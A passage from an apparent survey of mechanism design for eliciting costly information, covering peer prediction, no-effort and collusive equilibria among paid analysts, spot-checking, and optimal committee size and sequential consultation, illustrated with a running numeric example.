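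The original theorem took the agents' information as given. Obara (2003), in *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions*, extends it to agents whose hidden actions affect both their payoffs and what they privately know, and finds the condition under which the principal can still take the whole surplus. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, dispute how general full extraction is. A central issue is whether an agent's beliefs about the others reveal the agent's own preferences. Two analysts might hold the same beliefs about a colleague even though one has much lower research costs. Both then expect the same payoff from any bet about the colleague, so the principal can't use a menu of bets to charge more to the analyst with lower costs.

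*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails under either limited liability or risk aversion. Brooks and Du (2021) add that the designer may not know how the agents' information is related, and that the bets may be too complicated for people to use. Suppose the manager charges 5.625 upfront, believing that the colleague's accuracy is 3/4 when it is really 0.6. An analyst who knows this would do best to lower their own accuracy to 0.6 as well, but even then they would expect to lose 0.525 by taking the job, so they would turn it down.

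## Agents who agree without doing the work

If two analysts earn 10 each whenever their reports match, they can both write "up" without opening the company's accounts and collect 10 every time. Honest work would net each of them only 5.625 on average. If they both skip the work, the manager pays 20 instead of the 12.50 expected under honest work, and learns nothing about the company.

### Why comparing reports can't rule this out

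Azrieli proves that every scheme that bases payments only on reports has a no-effort equilibrium, in which no agent works, all send uninformative reports, and none would gain by being the only one to change. Suppose every analyst but one does no research. Their reports are then unrelated to the state, so researching the company would not help the remaining analyst predict them. Since the payment depends only on the reports, this analyst does best by picking the report with the highest expected payment and saving the cost of the research.

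The analysts then only have to choose what to write. This game has a finite number of options, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, although the analysts may have to choose at random. The proof works for any finite list of permitted messages, so a longer questionnaire doesn't help. It also works if analysts who make no effort still get a slightly informative signal, because an analyst gains nothing by using that signal when the others ignore theirs.

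The problem is worse with two analysts. To make honest work worthwhile, a contract must pay each analyst more for matching the colleague's report than for contradicting it, whichever report the colleague sends. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to write "up" without doing the work, or for both to write "down". Each analyst's largest payment comes from a match, and honest analysts sometimes fail to match, so at least one of these equilibria pays an analyst more than honest work does.

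Peer prediction, which scores each report by how well it predicts a colleague's, has the same weakness. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, note that dishonest equilibria of the original method often pay more than honesty. The version worked out earlier, with an 80% prior probability of a rise, pays each analyst 17.73 if both write "down", whereas honest work nets each of them 7.20.

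### When the truth is the easiest place to meet

Idle analysts still have to choose the same word. If they can't talk and neither word stands out, each has to guess, so they match half the time and earn 5 on average, less than honest work pays. Azrieli draws on Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points, the options that people who can't communicate expect one another to choose. When no word is focal, doing the research creates a focal point, because both signals tend to match the truth.

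This defense is fragile. Suppose an analyst thinks that the colleague works with probability h and otherwise writes "up" without working. Always writing "up" then earns the analyst 10 − 5h, while honest work nets at most 5 + 0.625h². Honest work is better only if h is above about 0.90, so a suspicion of about 10% that the colleague will write "up" regardless is enough to make the analyst do the same. If an idle colleague would toss a coin instead, the suspicion does no harm, because idling would earn the analyst only 5.

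With an 80% prior, "up" is the obvious word to choose. Under the cheapest contract, an analyst with an honest colleague nets 6.86 either by working or by always writing "up", so any suspicion that the colleague will always write "up" is enough to make doing the same more profitable. If both write "up", each earns 10.55. When the odds are even, a shared cue can help analysts coordinate in the same way. For example, two analysts who have both seen a cheerful headline about the company can each guess which word the other would pick.

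Analysts can also drift into agreement without intending to. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study agents whose signals can take many possible values but who can send only one of two reports. Each agent then needs a threshold, such as how optimistic to be before reporting "up". For several well-known schemes, most of the equilibria that exist with two signals disappear.

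Suppose two analysts are paid when their reports match, and each writes "up" only if they are very optimistic. An analyst exactly at the threshold will usually expect the colleague to be a little less optimistic and so to write "down". Writing "down" then pays better, so the analyst raises the threshold. The colleague does the same, and the thresholds keep rising until both write "down" about every company. Frongillo and colleagues use their results to design a scheme with more stable thresholds.

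### A third message

The manager can't remove every no-effort equilibrium, but can make analysts earn less in the remaining ones than from honest work. Azrieli does this by adding a third, meaningless message, called X here. Each cell of the table lists the first analyst's pay, then the second's.

| | Second writes "up" | Second writes "down" | Second writes X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writes "up" | 10.08, 10.08 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0, 0 |
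| First writes "down" | 0.08, 0.08 | 10.08, 10.08 | 0, 10.10 |
| First writes X | 10.10, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both analysts plan to write "up", the first can gain 0.02 by switching to X, and if both plan to write "down", the second can, so neither agreement is stable any longer. The best remaining idle equilibrium is for each to toss a coin between "up" and "down", which pays 5.08.

An analyst who has done the research expects to earn more by reporting the result than by writing X. After seeing "up", the first analyst expects the colleague to write "up" with probability 5/8, so writing "up" earns 5/8 × 10 + 0.08 = 6.33 on average, while writing X earns 5/8 × 10.10 = 6.31. Honest work nets 5.705, more than an analyst gets in any idle equilibrium, and the manager's expected bill rises only from 12.50 to 12.66. In general, the scheme adds a small amount λ to the payments for "up" and "down"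 and a slightly larger amount δ to the prize for X, with 5δ/8 < λ < δ.

The repair relies on an analyst breaking a profitable agreement to gain 0.02. It also fails if the analysts have a cue that they sometimes read differently. Suppose each glances at the company's website and is equally likely to get a good or bad impression, and their impressions match 70% of the time. Writing down the impression earns 7.08, while switching to X earns at most 7.07. The analysts can therefore stay idle and still earn more than they would from honest work.

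### Comparing answers to different questions

A manager who needs reports on many companies can compare answers across them. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, reward agents for agreeing about the same question and subtract the agreement to be expected anyway, which they estimate from different questions. In the running example, the method works as follows:

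1. The manager gives each analyst several companies in random order. Some companies go to both analysts, who don't know which.
2. Once the reports are in, the manager picks a shared company as the bonus question. Each analyst earns 10 if their reports on it agree.
3. The manager then takes the first analyst's report on a second company and the second analyst's report on a third. If these agree, each analyst loses 10.

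Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give an example with four tasks. Suppose the first analyst covers companies A and B, and the second covers B, C and D. Both write "up" for B, which earns them 10. The first wrote "down" for A, and the second wrote "down" for C and "up" for D. These reports on different companies agree in one of two comparisons, so the manager deducts 5. If both had written "up" for everything, the deduction would have been 10, leaving them nothing.

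| What both analysts do | Agreement on the same company | Agreement on different companies | Expected pay | Net of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at e = 0.25 and report honestly | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Always write "up" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Write "up" at random 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

(A formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh gives half the honest score, because their proof drops a factor of 2.)

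To show why every idle strategy earns zero, Shnayder and colleagues tabulate how much more often each pair of signals occurs on the same question than on different questions. In the running example, both signals are "up" with probability 5/16 when they concern the same company and 1/4 when they concern different companies, a difference of 1/16.

| | Second sees "up" | Second sees "down" |
|---|---|---|
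| First sees "up" | 1/16 | −1/16 |
| First sees "down" | −1/16 | 1/16 |

The expected score is the sum of the entries for which the two reports agree. Honest analysts agree only on the diagonal, so they score 1/8. Analysts who always write "up" agree in all four entries, which sum to zero, so they score zero. The score is also zero if only one analyst is idle, because each row and column sums to zero.

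The no-effort equilibrium still exists, but the analysts now earn less from it than from honest work. They can earn as much as honest analysts only if both do the research and reverse every report. Shnayder and colleagues consider this unlikely because the analysts would have to coordinate and would gain nothing.

The method fails if the analysts can tell which companies they share. Both could then write "up" for the shared companies, and for all the others the first could write "up" and the second "down". They would collect 10 every time without working.

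The method is expensive under limited liability, when payments can't be negative. Analysts who disagree about the bonus company but agree across different companies owe the manager 10. To avoid this, the manager can add 10 to every payment, which raises the expected cost per analyst and company to 11.25, compared with 6.25 for the plain matching contract. With an 80% prior, the costs are 16.88 and 7.48.

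Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that full effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted agent answers each question honestly and more accurately than a coin toss. As with the matching contract, an analyst's best choice of effort equals the average effort they expect from the colleague. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the colleague is a trusted analyst whose effort is 0.25. If everyone else chooses effort e, the average is 0.0025 + 0.99e, which equals e only when e = 0.25.

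But an analyst whose colleagues are idle would raise their own effort only to 0.0025 and gain about 0.00006, which is hardly a reason to change. If research is all or nothing, with a cost of 0.625 and an accuracy of 3/4, the manager would have to raise the stakes from 10 to 500 to get an idle analyst to do the research.

### More than two possible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, rewarding exact agreement still works if seeing one answer makes a colleague less likely to have seen each of the others. School grades usually don't meet this condition. Someone who would give an essay 1 out of 5 expects a colleague to give it 1 or 2, so both can gain by reporting 1 whether they would give it 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none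 of those with more.

The remedy, called Correlated Agreement, treats two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Honest agents then collect every positive difference between the actual and chance rates and none of the negative ones, so no other strategy can score higher. Agents who skip the work still score zero. The manager doesn't need to know in advance which answers go together. With enough questions, the manager can estimate this from the reports on one half and use the result to score the other half.

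*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) extends the approach to questions that are not alike. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) develops schemes in which an honest report earns at least as high an expected payment as any other report, whatever the other agents do. But if the analyst's colleagues are idle, every report earns the same, so the analyst has no reason to pay for research.

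### Agreeing on something cheaper to see

Comparing answers across questions stops analysts from agreeing blindly, but they can still base their answers on something other than what they were hired to investigate. Suppose half of the companies publish glossy annual reports, and both analysts glance at the covers and write "up" for the glossy ones and "down" for the rest. They always agree about the same company and agree about different companies half the time, so each earns 10 × (1 − 1/2) = 5, which is eight times what honest work nets.

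Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no way of scoring the reports avoids this problem in general. For any scheme that the principal can run without knowing how the signals are distributed, there are situations in which every agent prefers reporting a signal that takes little effort to obtain over reporting the one that takes more work.

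The proof needs only a signal that takes little effort to get and follows the same pattern as the results of research. Suppose glances at the cover produce "up" and "down" as often as research does, and two analysts' glances agree 5/8 of the time, as their research would. The manager can't tell reports based on glances from honest ones and has to pay the same for them, while each analyst saves 0.625 by not doing the research.

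Shnayder and colleagues show that under Correlated Agreement, agents have no reason to switch to another cue if the intended signal has a higher expected score than any alternative could. Analysts score badly if they use a cue that varies little from one company to the next. If only 3% of the companies have glossy reports, using that cue earns 0.58, slightly less than honest work. But to rely on this result, the manager would have to know about every cue the analysts might use, and most documents contain many.

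### Checking some reports against the truth

Occasionally paying to find out the truth lets the principal deter agents from agreeing blindly or relying on cues that take little effort to observe. Pay can then depend on the true answer for a random sample of questions. Gao and colleagues ask which of two such methods needs fewer checks. In both, the principal checks a report with some probability and pays for accuracy. When there is no check, the principal pays a fixed fee under the first method and compares the agents' reports under the second.

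Suppose research is all or nothing, with a cost of 0.625 and an accuracy of 3/4, and the manager pays 10 for a correct report on a checked company. An idle analyst is right half the time. With a fixed fee for unchecked reports, the checking probability p has to satisfy

p × 10 × (3/4 − 1/2) = 0.625

so the manager must check 25% of the reports. Honest work is then the best choice whatever the other analysts do.

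Now suppose the manager pays 10 for a match when there is no check. Honest analysts earn 6.25 from this, while analysts who all write "up" earn 10. The checks have to make up for that difference as well as the cost of research, so the manager has to check 70% of the reports before honest work is as profitable as all writing "up". To persuade a lone analyst to work while the others keep writing "up", the manager would have to check 75%. The many-question scheme gives the same two figures if the analysts share a free cue that splits the companies evenly.

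Gao and colleagues prove that checks alone never require a higher checking probability than checks combined with peer comparison, provided that analysts would prefer the idle equilibrium to the honest one if research were free and there were no checks. Under mild conditions, this holds for every scheme they know of that doesn't require knowledge of the signals' distribution. Comparing analysts with their peers gives each a reason to do what the group does, so when the group is idle, the checks have to overcome that reason too.

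Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checking as too wasteful at the scale of crowd work. The waste depends on how much the principal can pay for each correct answer. If the prize is 100 instead of 10, the manager needs to check only 2.5% of the reports, and the expected payment for checked reports stays at 1.875. Gao and colleagues have grades and reputation points in mind, which a teacher or website can't increase without limit. They count the checks but not the rewards, whereas a manager who pays in money must count both.

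A chain of comparisons can extend the effect of a few checks to many agents. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others in which trusted graders check the students at the top of a tree, and each lower layer is compared with the layer above. The checks give the top students a reason to work, which gives the next layer a reason to work, and so on down the tree. Honest work is then the only equilibrium, but the students have to know which layer they are in.

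### Agents who plan together

Even a minority can profit from an agreement. Suppose the manager pays each analyst 10 times the share of colleagues whose reports match theirs, and a group agrees to write "up" without working while everyone else stays honest. If the group makes up a share x of each member's colleagues, a member earns 5 + 5x. This exceeds the 5.625 from honest work when x is above 1/8, so a group of four among 17 analysts is enough.

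*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies how large a group must be to gain by abandoning honest reports when signals are free. The required size depends on whether members judge the plan before or after seeing their signals. In the running example, honest reporting with free signals earns 6.25. Before seeing their signals, members gain from always writing "up" if x is above 0.25. A member who has already seen "down" expects the honest analysts to write "down" too, and so gains only if x is above 0.4. If x is between 0.25 and 0.4, the group would agree to the plan in advance, but members who then saw "down" would regret it.

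Other kinds of collusion need enforcement. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models two strangers who agree to review each other's conference papers favorably. Once each has the other's paper, each does better to review it honestly, so neither expects the favor in return. Neither then has a reason to bid for the other's paper, or even to make contact. Such deals are nevertheless becoming more common, so the strangers must have some way to punish those who break them. Under a matching contract, agreeing without doing the work needs no punishment, because an analyst whose colleague writes "up" does best to write "up" as well.

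Gromb and Martimort calculate the cost of preventing several kinds of collusion. In their model, a project goes ahead only if two experts both report good news, and only then does anyone learn whether it succeeds. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and each expert either does no research or spends 0.625 on research that is right 3/4 of the time. If the experts don't collude, the cheapest contract pays each of them 4.44 if the project succeeds, 3.33 if both report bad news, and nothing otherwise. This gives each expert a rent of 1.67. But if both skip the research and report bad news, they earn 3.33 each, and the project never goes ahead.

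To break up such agreements, the principal can give the experts different contracts. One expert keeps the original contract, while the other earns 13.33 if both reports are good and the project succeeds, 10 for reporting bad news when the colleague reports good news, and a token amount for reporting good news when the colleague reports bad news. The second expert then prefers to switch to good news and collect the token amount if both plan to report bad news, and to switch to bad news and collect 10 if both plan to report good news. This rules out agreements to skip the work and give fixed reports, although Gromb and Martimort do not consider agreements in which the experts choose at random.

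The principal may also be tempted to cheat. When both experts report bad news, the principal owes each of them 3.33. The principal can secretly pay one of them a little more than that to report good news instead, which creates a disagreement and avoids paying the other. To remove this temptation, the contract must pay an expert who reports bad news the same amount whatever the other expert reports.

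| Collusion that the contract must prevent | Combined rent of the two experts |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| The principal bribes one expert | 5.00 |
| The experts agree in advance not to work | 6.67 |
| The principal bribes one expert, or the experts coordinate their reports after seeing their signals | 20.00 |

A single expert who gathers both signals would earn a rent of 12.50, so in the last case the principal is better off hiring only one expert.

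Most of this cost arises because nobody learns whether a rejected project would have succeeded. Gromb and Martimort show that if there is some chance of finding out, the principal can pay each expert separately for being right. The combined rent is then 2.50, and none of these forms of collusion is profitable. Occasional audits of rejected projects can therefore deter collusion, though the bonuses must be larger if audits are rare.

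But separate payments don't stop analysts from copying each other. Suppose the manager pays 5 for each correct report, and one analyst tells the other what the research showed. The second can submit the same report without working and expect 3.75, rather than the 3.125 expected from honest work. The first loses nothing by sharing, and the manager pays both analysts for the same research.

A 2015 working paper by Khanna, Peivandi and Schroder studies experts who can talk before they report. As Azrieli describes it, their scheme pays experts for being right about the state and for disagreeing with one another. Rewarding disagreement gives each expert less reason to help a colleague write the same report. Honest work is then the only equilibrium, even with this communication. The scheme requires payments that can depend on the true state, because otherwise the no-effort equilibrium always remains.

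## How many agents to hire and how hard each should work

More reports improve the decision but cost money, so the manager has to choose the number of analysts and their effort together. Suppose the manager never learns the truth, the odds are even, every analyst has accuracy 3/4, and the manager must either buy or stay out. The table applies Azrieli's formula for the cheapest contract, which pays an analyst only when all the reports agree.

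| Analysts | Expected payoff from the decision | Expected pay per analyst | Total pay | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – | 0 | 50 |
| Two | 75 | 6.25 | 12.50 | 62.50 |
| Three | 84.38 | 4.38 | 13.13 | 71.25 |
| Four | 84.38 | 3.94 | 15.77 | 68.61 |
| Five | 89.65 | 3.81 | 19.06 | 70.59 |

A lone analyst is missing because the manager would have nothing to compare the report with. At this accuracy, three analysts are best.

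### Why the third analyst is nearly free

The third analyst expects to earn 4.375 but raises total expected pay by only 0.625. Having a second colleague for each analyst makes it easier to tell honest work from guessing, so the expected pay of each of the first two falls from 6.25 to 4.375, a combined saving of 3.75.

If each analyst's accuracy is below about 0.72, hiring a third analyst lowers the total bill. At accuracy 0.7, two analysts cost 11.60 and three cost 11.10. A third analyst also lowers the bill at accuracy 0.75 if the manager initially thinks a rise is 80% likely. In that case, two analysts cost 14.96 and three cost 14.23.

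Even though a third analyst is cheap, a manager at the 80% prior should hire a group only if its advice is very good. A manager who hires nobody expects 80. Hiring two analysts of accuracy 3/4 leaves 71.29 after paying them, and hiring three leaves 72.96. One analyst who is always right, checked by a colleague of accuracy 5/6, costs 18.45 and leaves 81.55.

### Why equal analysts may deserve unequal jobs

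For a fixed total effort, uneven accuracies give the manager more information than equal ones, but they usually cost more. The next table compares pairs of analysts with identical abilities and costs, again with even odds.

| Accuracies | Expected payoff from the decision | Pay of the first | Pay of the second | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 3/4 | 75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 62.50 |
| 7/8 and 5/8 | 87.50 | 17.81 | 1.98 | 67.71 |
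| 7/8 and 3/4 | 87.50 | 10.31 | 4.58 | 72.60 |
| 7/8 and 7/8 | 87.50 | 7.81 | 7.81 | 71.88 |
| 1 and 5/6 | 100 | 12.50 | 5.56 | 81.94 |
| 1 and 1 | 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 80.00 |

Replacing two analysts of accuracy 3/4 with a pair at 7/8 and 5/8 raises total pay by 7.29 and the value of the decision by 12.50. If the manager can choose any effort levels, the best pair with equal effort is in the last row, but the manager can do better still by asking less of one analyst. That analyst earns less than half as much as the other, who is equally able. Azrieli points out that a principal's interests can lead to such unequal treatment without any prejudice.

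To see why, suppose two analysts each work at effort 0.25, and 0.01 of effort is moved from one to the other. The value of the decision rises by 1 because it depends on the better analyst. The bill rises by only 0.04 because, for small changes, the saving on one analyst almost offsets the added cost of the other.

This argument applies only when the decision is sensitive to small changes in belief around the prior. A manager who chooses what share of the fund to invest has no point near the prior where the best choice changes abruptly. For this manager, moving 0.05 of effort between the same two analysts adds 0.74 to the value of the decision but 0.93 to what the manager pays them, so the change isn't worth making.

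Azrieli's theorem shows that arbitrarily close to any decision problem there is another in which equal effort is not best, whatever the cost function, for any even number of agents. It does not rule out equal effort being best in some problems. The proof constructs the nearby problem by adding a tiny extra choice whose best answer changes exactly at the prior.

The number of agents has to be even because the other agents' reports can then cancel out, which returns the manager to the prior and lets the last two agents' reports determine the decision. With three analysts of accuracy 3/4 and a choice between buying and staying out, moving 0.05 of effort from one analyst to another raises the value by 0.125 and total pay by 0.19.

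### When asking for more work lowers the bill

The pair with accuracies 7/8 and 5/8 is also a poor choice because the manager could get better information for less money. Raising the weaker analyst's accuracy to 3/4 increases that analyst's expected pay from 1.98 to 4.58 but reduces the stronger analyst's from 17.81 to 10.31, so the manager pays 4.90 less in total.

Azrieli calls an agent's effort level dominated if asking that agent for more effort would reduce total expected pay. Asking for more always raises that agent's expected pay and lowers everyone else's, so an effort level is dominated when the others' combined pay would fall by more than that agent's pay would rise. The best contract never includes a dominated effort, whatever the decision, because more effort never makes the reports less useful.

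With two agents, sufficiently low effort is dominated whatever the cost function. As one agent's effort approaches zero, that agent's report becomes useless as a check on the other, whose expected pay then grows without limit. In the running example, the cheapest partner has accuracy 0.71 for an analyst of accuracy 3/4, 0.78 for one of accuracy 7/8, and 0.83 for one who is always right.

With more agents, the others can still check one another if one does almost nothing. Azrieli proves that very low effort is dominated in this case too if the marginal cost of effort and its slope are both zero at zero effort. The first bit of effort then hardly raises the agent's own pay, but it immediately improves the check on everyone else. The running example does not meet this condition because its marginal cost rises steadily from the start. Even so, adding a third analyst of accuracy 0.6 to two of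 accuracy 3/4 reduces the bill from 12.50 to 11.81.

### Quality over quantity

Whether the manager should ever hire a large group depends on c′(0), the marginal cost of effort when an agent does no work. An agent with effort e must be paid at least (0.5 + e)c′(e) in expectation, which is the expected payment when the truth is known. If c′(0) is above zero, this payment is more than c′(0)/2 however little the agent works, so a large group is expensive even if each member barely works.

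Azrieli compares such a group with two agents who are always right, who together cost 2c′(0.5) and whose reports are at least as informative as any others. The best contract therefore never uses more than

4c′(0.5) ÷ c′(0)

agents. If effort costs e²/2 + e and the prior is even, marginal cost rises from 1 to 1.5, and the limit is six. This holds for every decision, including ones where accuracy is extremely valuable.

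The comparison also holds when agents are not perfectly accurate. Under the same cost function, two agents of accuracy 5/6 cost 2.89, and six or more agents cost more. The larger group also provides less information if none of its members works harder than either member of the pair and its total effort is no greater than the pair's.

In the running example, the first unit of effort is free at the margin, so this limit disappears. Suppose one analyst is always right and the others serve only as checks. The lowest bill is 18.05 with one checker, 17.74 with two, and 16.83 with ten checkers of accuracy 0.54. Adding more checkers keeps lowering the bill toward 16.48, though it never gets there. In practice a manager would stop adding them early, because recruiting and briefing each one takes time, which the model leaves out.

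### What depends on the simple model

Azrieli derives the cost formula for two states and two possible signals. The formula keeps the same form when agents have different costs, and the cheapest contract still pays only for unanimous reports even when the signals are more accurate in one state than in the other. Azrieli leaves open whether these results extend to more states and signals.

The results on unequal effort and on replacing many weak agents with a few strong ones also depend on this model, because they rely on the theorem about uneven accuracies. The idea that a more accurate colleague provides a better check is more robust, since the principal can always add noise to the improved report and keep the old contract.

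### Asking one after another

A manager with three analysts, each right with probability 3/4, doesn't always need all three reports. If the first two agree, the third can't change the decision. A manager who asks them in turn and stops when two agree makes the same decisions as one who asks all three, but uses 2.375 analysts on average. Whether this saves money depends on how the manager pays them.

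The table gives the lowest expected total payment when research is all-or-nothing, with a cost of 0.625 and an accuracy of 3/4. When asking the analysts in turn, the manager doesn't tell them their position or what anyone else has reported.

| What the manager pays for | All three at once | In turn, stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct report, once the truth is known | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Agreement, when the truth never comes out | 6.56 | 7.42 |
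| Being in the majority, with one fee for a randomly chosen member | 15.00 | 11.88 |

If the manager later learns the truth, stopping early saves the whole cost of the unneeded reports, but otherwise it removes useful checks. If the first two analysts agree, the manager never gets a third report to compare with theirs. If they disagree, their reports cancel out and can't be used to check the third. The manager can therefore motivate the analysts only by paying the first two when they agree, and the payment must be large enough to motivate an analyst who might turn out to be third.

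The last row follows the model in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025), where the principal pays a fixed fee to one of the agents whose advice prevails and hires that agent to carry it out. Asking agents in turn helps because an agent who is asked knows that the question is still open and that fewer others are likely to share the chance of earning the fee, so each has more to gain from research. Shen proves that asking in turn, and stopping as soon as no remaining report could change the decision, keeps agents working at a higher research cost than asking everyone at once. No other scheme that always follows the evidence can keep them working at an even higher cost.

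Secrecy is essential in this scheme. An analyst who knows that the first two disagreed has no reason to do the research, because whatever the analyst reports will be in the majority. If the order is hidden, the analyst can't tell this case from others in which the research is worth doing. Shen shows that revealing something about earlier reports never makes an unworkable scheme work, because agents would then need a sufficient reason to work whatever they learned, rather than only on average.

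These results assume that the principal and the agents agree about how reliable the principal's own information is. Suppose a manager believes a private hunch is right more than 75% of the time, while three analysts, each with 75% accuracy, believe it is right at most 58% of the time. An analyst may then gain by guessing what the overconfident manager already thinks, or by backing the less popular answer and sharing the fee with fewer colleagues. Shen proves that no order of consulting the analysts removes these incentives, however cheap the research. Consulting enough additional analysts does, because the winning and losing groups become closer in size and an analyst gains less by joining the smaller one.

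Asking agents one at a time can also help when they work without pay because they care about the decision. Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, study a group whose members all want the same outcome. They find that the best mechanism asks members one at a time in random order, again without revealing the order or the earlier reports.

*Costly Expertise* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) studies a principal who is inclined to abandon a project and consults at most two unpaid experts. The best scheme asks the second expert only if the first recommends going ahead. The second can therefore infer from being asked that their report will decide the outcome, and works harder than if the principal had asked both at once. The first also works harder, because a favorable report is now more likely to lead to a sound decision. If the marginal cost of accuracy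 p is (p − 1/2)/(1 − p), both experts choose an accuracy of 0.62 when asked together. When they are asked in turn, the first chooses 0.63 and the second 0.69.

### Panels without individual pay

Adding an analyst reduces what the manager must pay the others only if the manager can base each analyst's pay on that analyst's own report. *Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees* (Teshima, 2024) studies a manager who sees only the committee's decision and, later, the truth. Every member gets the same reward, and a member's work matters only when the others are evenly split, so each is tempted to leave the research to the others.

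The table shows what this costs with the same all-or-nothing research and even odds.

| Analysts | Expected payoff from the decision | Total cost of paying for correct individual reports | Total cost of paying everyone for a correct group decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Three | 84.38 | 5.63 | 16.88 |
| Five | 89.65 | 9.38 | 53.13 |

The manager does best with five analysts under individual pay, keeping 80.27, and with one analyst under group pay, keeping 73.13. Under group pay, three analysts would be better than one only if a right decision were worth more than 160.

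Teshima proves that group pay costs least when it leads the committee to decide by majority, because majority rule gives each member the most ways to change the result. If the principal starts out indifferent, the best committee size is finite and odd, unless the principal does best with no committee. This best size first rises and then falls as the signals become more accurate. More accurate signals make research more rewarding, but eventually they make colleagues so reliable that one more report rarely changes the decision.

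A panel may be unpaid and rely on its members' interest in the result. Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, prove that such a panel can make full use of everyone's research only if the last member's signal improves the decision by at least its cost to that member. Suppose each member values a right decision at 10. On a panel of three, the other two members disagree with probability 3/8, and when they do, the third member's research raises the chance of a right decision from 1/2 to 3/4. The research is therefore worth 10 × 3/8 × 1/4 = 0.94 to each member, more than its cost of 0.625. On a panel of five it is worth only 0.53, so a majority vote won't keep all five working.

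The designer may still prefer a larger panel, with a rule that deliberately wastes some of its information. Gerardi and Yariv show that when research takes little enough effort and there are plenty of candidates, the best rule sometimes goes against the evidence. Under an ordinary vote, an idle member who always says "guilty" changes the verdict only in close cases, where a mistake does little harm on average. A rule that sometimes convicts on weaker evidence makes that idle vote more harmful, which gives the member a reason to follow the trial. If signals are very accurate, the designer can confine these deliberate mistakes to nearly even splits, which seldom occur.

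The best panel size can rise or fall as signals become more accurate. In one of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, it is 13 when accuracy is 0.55, 24 when it is 0.65 and 15 when it is 0.75. In another, a designer who always follows the evidence does slightly better with members of accuracy 0.85 than with members of accuracy 0.95, because ten of the less accurate members will work but only four of the more accurate ones.

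Choosing a panel that is too large may do little harm. Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, study panels whose members share a goal, decide simultaneously whether to buy information, and then make the best use of what they have. The best size is bounded, but any larger panel does better than a panel two members smaller than the best size.

*The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* shows that if members can choose how much to learn, each learns less as the panel grows. Their combined information can still increase, but it grows without limit only if the first unit of information has a marginal cost of zero. The same condition removes Azrieli's limit on the number of paid agents.

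## When the decision affects what agents are paid or what they want

In the running example, the company's value rises or falls whether or not the manager buys, and the analysts don't care what the manager does. If the manager pays 5 for a correct report, an analyst with accuracy 3/4 expects 3.75 whatever the manager decides. The manager can therefore design the payments as if there were no decision to make, then take whatever action looks best given the reports. The manager doesn't have to promise anything about the decision, because the best action is the one the manager would choose anyway.

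This separation no longer holds if the decision determines what anyone will learn about the truth, or if the agents want a particular decision. The principal may then gain by promising to take a worse action in some cases, but the promise works only if the agents believe it.

### When a rejected project reveals nothing

Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 120. If it is rejected, nobody learns how it would have turned out. Research is all or nothing. Each piece costs 0.625 and gives a signal that is right 3/4 of the time.

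For one expert and one signal, the cheapest contract that Gromb and Martimort find pays 5 if the expert recommends the project and it succeeds, and 2.5 if the expert advises against it. The principal can't check advice to reject, so an expert who gathers no information can always collect 2.5 by advising against the project. The expert's rent is therefore 2.5, twice what it would be if the principal always learned the truth.

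A second signal is useful because the project loses money on average at even odds, so the principal wants to go ahead only if both signals are good. If one expert had to do both pieces of research or neither, the principal could pay 10 for a success and 5 for a rejection, and the rent would double to 5. But an expert who can stop after one signal has no reason to get another, because a second signal that agrees with the first leaves the recommendation the same, and one that disagrees makes the odds even again, so that the expert expects 5 from either recommendation.

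The expert will gather the second signal only if the principal pays more for a rejection than the expert would expect to earn by recommending a project that is equally likely to succeed or fail. The higher payment for rejection makes it more tempting to reject every project without research, so the payment for success has to rise too. The cheapest contract pays 18.33 for a success and 12.50 for a rejection.

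Two experts with one signal each cost much less than one expert with both, because the principal can make the payment for reporting a bad signal depend on the other expert also reporting one. This doesn't work with a single expert. The project is rejected whether one signal is bad or both are, so the expert would claim whichever combination paid more.

| Who does the research | Value of the decision | Total expected pay | Net payoff |
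|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, one signal | 22.50 | 3.13 | 19.38 |
| One expert, two signals | 24.38 | 13.75 | 10.63 |
| Two experts, one signal each | 24.38 | 4.58 | 19.79 |

The second signal adds 1.875 to the value of the decision and costs only 0.625 to produce, so a principal who could watch the research would want it. A principal with only one expert does better without it, and goes ahead with some projects that a second signal would have stopped. (The comparison assumes that nobody colludes.)

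Gromb and Martimort also consider a principal who promises to go ahead with a small fraction of rejected projects, chosen at random. If the fraction is 1%, the principal can pay each expert 2.5 for a correct report when the project goes ahead normally and 250 when it goes ahead as a test. Total expected pay falls from 4.58 to 3.75. The tests cost 0.34 on average, so the principal's net payoff rises to 20.28. Rarer tests with larger prizes would raise it slightly more.

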